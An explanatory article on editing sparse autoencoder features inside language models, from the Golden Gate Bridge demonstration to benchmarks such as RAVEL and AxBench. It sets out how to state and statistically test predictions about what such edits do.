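# Testing whether edits to sparse concepts change a language model's behaviour predictably

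## Sparse concepts in a language model and how they are edited

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have found ways to rewrite these numbers as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Many of the items become active for a recognisable subject, such as a landmark, a language or a bug in computer code. An item with a human-readable name is a *sparse concept*, sparse because only a few items are active at any moment. Each concept is also a number inside the computation, so a researcher can make an *edit* by changing that number while the model runs, and see what the model then writes.

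*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) listed, as one benefit of a good dictionary, the ability to change a network's behaviour "in predictable ways" by changing the values of some of the dictionary's entries. It takes experiments to find out whether raising a concept called X makes the output more X and changes little else, and designing them requires some knowledge of exactly what the edit changes.

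### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

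After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The program uses these to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Perplexity is a summary of such probabilities over a given text.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that a researcher inserts at a middle layer can influence every later layer. Each chosen token also becomes part of the next input, so a modest shift in the logits at one step can change the rest of the answer.

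### Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activations. The simplest way to strengthen a concept, finding its neuron and turning it up, usually fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so turning it up would affect all four.

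The usual explanation for why some neurons respond to several concepts is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when concepts outnumber neurons, each concept cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several.

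*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to store five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were active often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, because one concept switching on looks a little like its neighbours switching on. Rare concepts are seldom active together, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

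### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the concepts are directions, researchers usually find them with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the finished model. Some developers instead build a concept layer into the model itself. This account follows *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

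Take the residual stream at one token, a vector $\mathbf{x}$. The *encoder* computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The dictionary entry is a *feature* and $f_i$ is its *activation*, that is, how strongly it is on. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

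$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's *direction*, what the feature adds to the stream when it is on, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The sum on the right penalises activation and so pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the direction, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. After training, one can rescale each direction to length one and multiply its activation by the original length.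 The formulas below assume this rescaling.

This penalty on activity also makes the SAE underestimate the activations of active features, a problem called shrinkage. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest, which had about a million features.

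The features differ from the model's individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compared how distinctly the activations of SAE features and of the underlying models' neurons separate different concepts. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's summary in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the features separated concepts more distinctly.

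### How features get their labels

Training produces features with numbers but no names, and there can be millions of them, too many for people to read through by hand. Using a language model to write the names goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for SAEs.

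The researchers run the model over ten million tokens of text and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they show a second model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens highlighted and their activations listed, and ask it for a brief description, called the *label*. A scoring model must then use the label alone to identify which of a set of new excerpts activate the feature. Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features.

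In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) labelled features tied to single languages by the same procedure and got a respectable median accuracy of about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. But this accuracy only measures how well the labels can be used to recognise the text that turns a feature on, not whether they describe what the feature does to the model's output.

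### Three ways to edit a feature

The most direct edit is to *add* a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Andrylie and colleagues use this form, where $m_i$ is the largest activation the feature reaches on a specified corpus. Setting $\alpha = 2$ pushes the feature by twice that maximum, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses it. Every token gets the same push.

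*Clamping* fixes the activation at a chosen value $c$, whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues do it in three steps. They run the SAE and set aside what it failed to reconstruct, the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. They overwrite $f_i$ with $c$ and decode again. Then they add $\mathbf{e}$ back and let the model's remaining layers run on the result. They repeat this at every token position. Because the decoder is a plain sum, all the other features cancel out and what remains is short:

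$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

So clamping adds the feature's direction to the stream in an amount that depends on the token. The amount is $c$ where the feature was off and zero where its activation was already $c$. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but $c$ may be negative, which moves the stream in the opposite direction.

*Ablation* is clamping to zero:

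$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Ablating a feature has no effect on tokens where the feature is already off, so an ablation test needs prompts that activate it. An edit that adds to the feature or clamps it to a higher value can work on any token.

The error has to be added back because the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is lossy. With 65% of the variance explained, up to about a third is missing from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and feeding $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ alone to the later layers would disturb the output even without an edit. With the error restored, clamping a feature to its existing value changes nothing, so any change in the text is due to the edit. However, the error may also contain traces of the concept under study, which ablating one feature doesn't remove.

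The size of an edit is called its *strength*, and the number is hard to interpret without its unit, which differs between papers. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and typically try values from −10 to 10. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw activations between 100 and 575.

### A worked example in two dimensions

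Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions and the dictionary had three features, labelled *bridge*, with direction (1, 0), *fog*, with direction (−0.5, 0.87), and *recipe*, with direction (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same vectors as its weights and adds no constants. At some token, the stream is $\mathbf{x}$ = (2, 0.2).

The encoder gives *bridge* an activation of 2. For *fog* it computes −1 + 0.17, which is negative, so the activation becomes zero. The same happens for *recipe*. The reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is (0, 0.2). The table shows the stream after three edits, with the error added back, and the activations the encoder would compute from the new vector.

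| Edit | Stream afterwards | *bridge* | *fog* | *recipe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate *bridge* | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clamp *bridge* to 6 | (6, 0.2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp *fog* to 4 | (0, 3.7) | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

Clamping *bridge* has the expected effect, but clamping *fog* to 4 also removes *bridge*. The two directions overlap by −0.5, so a push of 4 along *fog* moves the stream by −2 along *bridge*, which cancels it exactly. The ablation also has a small side effect, since the leftover error now registers as a trace of *fog*. Real models have thousands of dimensions and directions much closer to right angles, so each unit of strength affects other features far less. The side effects still grow in proportion to the strength, and they can affect many features at once.

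### Other ways to get the same change

Several alternatives to editing a feature need no dictionary. *Prompting* means instructing the model in words, for example to mention baseball in every answer. A *difference-in-means vector* is the average activation on texts that show a concept minus the average on texts that lack it. Researchers add a multiple of this vector to the stream, as they would with a feature's direction. *Low-rank finetuning* (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices, on examples of the wanted behaviour.

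### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The technique became famous in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues edited one of the 34 million features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put an edited model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison (2024) saved a recipe from the demo that ends with the cook pouring warm chocolate over the bridge.

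Templeton and colleagues had inferred what the feature meant only from texts that activate it. They then tested it on prompts where it was inactive, and the bridge still appeared in the model's output. They point out that a feature can respond reliably to a subject and yet have no function in the model, but the demonstration ruled that out for this feature.

The Golden Gate Bridge demo is weak evidence that edits are predictable. From the feature's label, a reader could predict that the model would talk about the bridge, but not that it would claim to *be* the bridge. Both outcomes passed as confirmation because nobody had specified beforehand what would count as a failed prediction. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change", which accurately describes the activations, since only one of 34 million features was changed directly. But the demo came with a warning not to expect "reasonable"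 responses, so the edit had also damaged the model's ability to answer questions.

Another problem is that Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge and its companion examples because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical. The strength needed to produce interesting behaviour varied from feature to feature, and at around 100 times the maximum the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. In another edit, they pushed a code-error feature far below zero and the model rewrote a faulty program correctly, but only with an extra prompt marker at the end of the input. They call that result delicate.

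Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where editing a feature had worked and built a difference-in-means vector from the same handful of examples. The vector worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. Because they included only cases where feature editing had worked, the comparison could not show the vector succeeding where a feature failed, and they left a rigorous comparison to future work. Someone who knew only the feature's label and the strength of the edit could have predicted that Claude would mention the bridge, but would have had little basis for predicting how often it would do so, what half the strength would do, or whether the model could still add two numbers.

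## Stating what an edit should do before making it

To test an edit properly, a researcher has to write down the expected result before making the change. Nobody did this for the Golden Gate Bridge edit. A usable prediction specifies the behaviour that should change, the direction and size of the change, the prompts it covers, and what should stay the same.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, puts these parts into mathematical form. Choose a number that measures the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits or a sentiment score. Let $q$ be the list of changes in that number that the researcher asks for, one per prompt, and $F$ the list of changes that the edit produces. The edit reaches its target if

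$$\frac{\|q - F\|}{\|q\|} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. With a single prompt, a requested rise of 4 and a tolerance of 0.25, any rise between 3 and 5 passes, so overshooting is as much a miss as undershooting. Zhang, who also proposes a protocol of six measures, then runs the edited model on separate prompts where the output should not change. There are limits on the average change on those prompts and on the size of the edit itself.

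### Predictions from the label and from trial edits

Suppose a feature has the label "fog". A researcher who has read only the label can predict that raising the feature will put more fog in the model's stories. Another researcher raises it on twenty prompts, notices that the stories are often set in San Francisco, and predicts the same for new prompts. That prediction may well come true, and it is useful to anyone who wants stories set there, but its success is not evidence for the label, which was wrong or at best incomplete.

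Researchers can also choose a feature by making trial edits. They might try a thousand features and keep whichever one makes the model write about fog, without using the labels. Such a *fitted* edit can work on held-out prompts even if every label in the dictionary is wrong.

An edit's strength is the hardest part to predict from a label, because a label contains no number and Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed varied between features. A reasonable compromise is to take the behaviour and its direction from the label, set the strength using trial prompts, and report the source of each.

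### Five claims and the evidence for each

"The edit worked" can mean several things. The table lists them in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The output changed | Edited and unedited outputs for the same prompts, enough of them to rule out ordinary random variation |
| It changed as the label suggests | A measure of the target behaviour chosen beforehand, and a random-direction control |
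| It changed by the stated amount | A predicted range, and an estimate precise enough to fall inside or outside it |
| It did so on new prompts | The same result on held-out prompts |
| Little else changed | Separate measures of what should stay the same, each with a tolerance |

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration supports the first two claims, but not the third or the fifth.

### A complete prediction

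Here is an invented example for a feature labelled "the sea".

- Edit: clamp the feature to three times its maximum activation on a named corpus, at every token.
- Prompts: 200 different requests for a short story, none of which mentions water and none of which helped to choose the feature or the strength.
- Target behaviour: the story mentions the sea, a ship or a coast. A judge decides yes or no without knowing which stories come from the edited model.
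- Size: the share of such stories rises from about 10% without the edit to between 50% and 70%.
- Unchanged: accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic questions falls by less than five percentage points, and the stories stay in English.
- Basis: the behaviour and direction come from the label, the range from trial edits on 50 other prompts.

The researcher also needs a rule for deciding whether the effect was the predicted size. One option is to compute a 95% confidence interval for the share of sea stories, using a method whose intervals contain the true share in about 95% of repeated experiments. The prediction passes if the whole interval lies between 50% and 70%, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

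### How many outputs a verdict needs

Suppose that 12 of 20 stories mention the sea. The observed share is 60%, in the middle of the predicted range. For a share $\hat p$ among $n$ outputs, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 12 out of 20 it runs from about 39% to 78%. The true share could be well below the predicted range or well above it, so twenty stories cannot settle the matter. With 120 out of 200, the share is still 60% but the interval is about 53% to 67%, and the prediction passes.

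The simpler textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, advises against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. If all 20 stories mentioned the sea, the textbook interval would have no width, implying that the true share was certainly 100%. The Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

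These calculations treat the outputs as independent. Stories written to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so two hundred stories from ten prompts give less information than two hundred from different prompts. Checking that other behaviour stays within its tolerance also requires a large sample, which is why the example uses 1,000 arithmetic questions to detect a drop of five points.

### Changing a name in a sentence

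For free text, a person has to decide what counts as a successful edit, but in some narrow tasks the task itself determines the right outcome. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used such a task with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which name comes first.

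To find out what changing Mary to Anna should do, the researchers run the model on the same sentence with Anna in place of Mary. They copy the resulting activations into the run on the original sentence, at chosen points in the part of the model that handles this task. They treat the token the model then predicts as the correct outcome. An edit's score is the share of sentences on which it makes the model predict the same token.

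The benchmark is a *supervised dictionary*, which has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for Mary is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the indirect object, minus the average over all sentences. An edit subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's. The directions were computed from 20,000 sentences and checked on another 5,000, with a sentence template that the first set lacked. After these edits, the model's output generally matched the right outcome more than 80% of the time. For the subject's name, however, the unedited model's output often matched it already, so a high score there is weak evidence that the edit worked.

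The SAEs did worse. For each sentence, an algorithm removed or added up to two, four or six features, choosing those that brought the activation closest to the copied one. This is an extreme form of fitting, because the algorithm uses the target activation for every sentence. Edits using SAEs trained only on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits using SAEs trained on general web text, the usual kind, often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs did about as well as task-specific SAEs whose directions were kept at their random starting values.

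Makelov and colleagues also tested a method closer to predicting an edit's effect from a feature's label. They chose the features whose firing best matched an attribute value, without looking at the copied activation. With the task-specific SAEs, this worked nearly as well as the fitted choice, so a feature's apparent meaning was a fair guide to its effect in that case. They studied one task and one small model, and did not tune their SAEs exhaustively.

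Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the same task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to test the size of a change, which matching a token does not test. They fit a simple formula that predicts the difference between the two names' logits after an edit, and score each method by its squared error. For the subject's name, replacing the whole output of selected model components gave an error of 2.82, and directions trained on the task gave 2.08. They did not report SAE results for this task.

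### Moving Paris to Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a larger test around facts such as a city's country, continent and language. The researchers set the features that supposedly encode Paris's country to the values they have when the model reads about Tokyo. The model should then say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that people in Paris speak French.

The test yields two scores. *Cause* is the share of questions about the target attribute where the answer switches to the other city's value. *Isolation* is the share of questions about the remaining attributes where the answer survives. The overall score is their average:

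$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The data contain 3,552 cities with 150 prompt templates, plus Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One version of the test holds out a quarter of the entities for the final evaluation, and another holds out a quarter of the templates.

On Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, SAE features scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new templates. Replacing the entire activation scored about 40%. The best method, which used directions trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. The test mostly uses questions that the model answers correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with almost no Cause and perfect Isolation. The SAE edits were therefore slightly worse than doing nothing, though part of the damage may come from the SAE's imperfect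 reconstruction.

None of the methods could change a city's country without also affecting its language, even those that trained directions to keep the two apart. Latitude and longitude were similarly hard to separate. A prediction that changing a city's country will leave its language unchanged may therefore fail because of how the model stores the two facts, however good the dictionary is.

These figures are from 2024, and SAE scores on RAVEL are now around 70%. Most of the recent figures follow the procedure in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs. They use 7,000 examples to train a mask that selects which features to transfer from Tokyo to Paris, and another 3,000 to test it. They train the mask on both goals at once, whereas Huang and colleagues picked SAE features with a simple classifier. They also use a newer model and only the 500 entities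 on which that model is most accurate, so the rise from below 50% does not measure progress in SAEs alone. Directions trained for the task reach 87% under this procedure.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. So the edits fail to make about three in ten of the intended changes, and they alter about a quarter of the answers they should leave unchanged.

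The two parts are worth reading separately. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause but only 0.001 for the overall score. Since the overall score is the average of the two parts, Isolation must have moved the opposite way by nearly as much. Chanin calculates that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.075 for Cause, or 0.004 for the overall score.

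### When a fitted edit succeeds without meaningful features

A score of 70% may not mean that the SAE has found the model's concept of a country. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. These scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for normal SAEs. Their directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which left some room for learning. But SAEs with frozen random directions still scored between 0.57 and 0.62, above the 0.5 of an edit that does nothing.

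A likely reason is that a mask trained on thousands of examples, with dictionaries of about 74,000 features to draw on, can build a useful edit from many directions that mean little individually. In the name task, where an edit could use at most six features, random directions did much worse than trained ones on the same type of SAE. Capping the number of features therefore makes a test more demanding, and testing a single named feature is the most demanding case.

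Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with the model's neurons, again using a trained mask to choose among them. The table gives their RAVEL results for Gemma 2 2B as percentages of correct outcomes, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The edit should change the answers to half the questions and leave the rest unchanged, so making no edit would again score about 50%.

| Edited units | Continent | Country | Language |
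|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

SAE features did no better than neurons, the units SAEs are meant to improve on. Fitted methods can still improve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team made significant gains on this benchmark by using non-linear maps instead of plain directions. Those gains improve control, but they aren't evidence about labels because these tests never use them.

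### From closed tasks to free text

RAVEL and the name task can test edits strictly because each question has one short answer that the researchers know. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such tests work only for concepts with reliable ground truth, which are a small part of what a model represents. For a feature labelled "flattery" or "dry humour", researchers have no second prompt whose activations define the right outcome.

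The edits also differ in strength and in how many tokens they change. RAVEL edits one token, giving features values that they take when the model reads about another city. The Golden Gate Bridge edit held a feature at ten times its maximum at every token, so a good RAVEL score is weak evidence of how a model will behave under such strong edits. A short factual answer also ends before the effects of an edit can build up, whereas in a story a feature that barely changes the opening may dominate the text by the end.

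## Choosing a concept whose name describes its effect

In free text, the prediction has to come from the feature's label, but most labels describe only the texts that activate the feature. Turning the feature up may do something else. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The feature activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, so the texts that activate it have no simple theme. A label based on those texts would miss an effect that is easy to name.

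A feature can make the model write a different word from the one it fires on. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that fires on the word "primary". At low and medium strengths, editing the feature had no visible effect on the text. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

### Why detection and effect differ

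The encoder determines when a feature is on, but an edit adds the feature's decoder direction, and SAE training doesn't optimise that direction to have a recognisable effect on the text. Jørgensen and Hansen treat SAE features as detectors without known labels. They take the decoder's direction to represent the concept because the encoder's weights may also reflect other signals.

A correlation between a feature and an output doesn't show what editing the feature will do. Suppose two numbers inside a model always rise and fall together, but the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone doesn't affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate a general result. From ordinary texts, we can learn how the output responds only along the directions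 in which activations vary from text to text. If an edit pushes in any other direction, we can't determine the size or the sign of its effect from those texts.

Guo and colleagues also give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which they picked afterwards as an illustration. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of how their activations relate to the answer. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

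### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues separate *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which mainly influence the tokens it writes. They give every feature a score for each role.

Both scores start from the *logit lens*, which treats a feature's direction as if it were the residual stream after the last layer and converts it into a logit for every token. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form a list $L$. For the input score, the researchers take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and note the token in each where it peaks. If $T$ is the set of these peak tokens, the score is the fraction of them on the list:

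$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an edit. The researchers run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt. They find the token from $L$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

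where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the edit minus $P$ without it. Since the vocabulary is very large, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top. The score is therefore roughly the probability that the edit gives to the likeliest word on the feature's list.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A feature whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, this feature made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

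Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. Both scores were low in the layers that followed, and in the last third the early pattern was reversed. Most features had at least one score near zero. A few scored well on both, but even these often promoted a word that commonly appears with the expected word. For example, raising a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

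Filtering by output score makes edits more effective. The researchers counted how many words from a feature's list appeared in each short continuation. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6. Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. However, some improvement was expected because the filter and the outcome measure use the same word list.

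AxBench provides a more independent check, using a judge to rate the edited model's text against a description of the concept. Filtering features at a threshold of 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the lower SAE scores published by AxBench's creators. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gains are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The filtered averages also cover fewer concepts, and filtering does not help a researcher who needs a particular concept if its feature fails the filter.

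A high output score shows that a feature promotes the words on its own list, but the researcher still has to check whether those words match the published label.

### Labels written from a feature's effect

An alternative is to base the label on the feature's effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this with the usual labels, which are based on texts that activate the feature. VocabProj has a language model describe the feature from the 50 tokens at each end of its logit-lens ranking. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random text snippets and bases the description on the tokens whose logits change most.

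The researchers test each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the sentences meant to activate the feature do so more, on average, than the others. For the output test, the researchers generate 12 short texts while clamping the feature, and 12 more for each of two random features. A judge reads the label and picks which of the three sets it describes, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

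Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from effects did better on the output test. For features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge matched 49% of the ordinary labels to the right texts, 57% of the VocabProj labels and 55% of the TokenChange labels. Combining activating texts with effects gave the best labels on both tests. The output test is a lenient test of a prediction because the judge only has to tell the right feature from two random ones. The label "animals" could be matched correctly to a feature that makes the model write only about birds.

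Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared pairs of labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The activation label and the VocabProj label were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the activation label, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One feature fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13%.

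Effect-based labels can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks a token's position in the sentence, for example, may not promote any words that indicate its role. VocabProj derives its label from the model's weights without running an edit, so a successful edit is new evidence for the label. TokenChange derives its label from an edit's effect on the next token, so the label needs to be tested on a different effect, such as a change in the subject of a whole story.

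### Scoring how well a label fits an effect

Paulo and colleagues put a number on the fit between a label and an edit. In *intervention scoring*, a scorer model reads text written with the edit and text written without it, and computes how probable the label is in each case. For a label $z$, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{edited text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{unedited text})\right]$$

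averaged over prompts. If the edited text makes the label twice as probable, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

A strong enough edit can make any feature look easy to interpret, because it can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare edits of equal strength. They measure strength by how far the edit shifts the next-token probabilities, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At equal strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a randomly initialised one, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

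They then compared these scores with how well ordinary labels identified the tokens that activate the same features. The correlation was slightly negative, so features that were harder to describe by their inputs tended to be somewhat easier to describe by their effects. The two scores are for different labels, so this doesn't mean that an accurate activation label is a poor predictor of a feature's effects.

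### Do more interpretable dictionaries give better edits?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whole dictionaries, training 90 SAEs on three models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured an SAE's interpretability by how accurately each feature's label predicted which new text would activate the feature. They measured its usefulness by amplifying 100 of its features and scoring the resulting text with AxBench's method.

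The interpretability of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was weakly related to how well it worked for steering, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). In about 65% of SAE pairs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relation was clearest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, where the correlation was 0.54. There was no clear relation in SAEs with 160 or more active features per token.

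The study uses one average per SAE, so it can help someone choose between SAEs, but it doesn't show whether the better-labelled features within an SAE are better to edit.

### Picking features by a trial push

Wang and colleagues also propose a way of finding effective features that ignores labels. They define *token confidence* as the negative average log-probability of the $k$ likeliest next tokens:

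$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Despite the name, a lower value means the model is more confident. $\Delta C_k$ is the change in this value when they raise a feature. With $k = 1$, which worked best, the value depends only on the probability of the most likely token. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.69 and $\Delta C_1$ is −0.92. Features with a large change in either direction become candidates. The table gives the average steering scores, on a scale from 0 to 2.

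| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their method has a 52.52% advantage over the output score. They got this figure by subtracting one percentage gain over the unselected features from another. Dividing the scores in the table directly gives advantages of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets of candidates for each SAE and kept the one with the best steering score, which probably makes the averages somewhat too high.

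After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Token confidence identifies features that have a strong effect of any kind, which would include a feature that only makes the model repeat a comma. The measure is therefore useful for discarding inert features, but it doesn't test whether a label is right.
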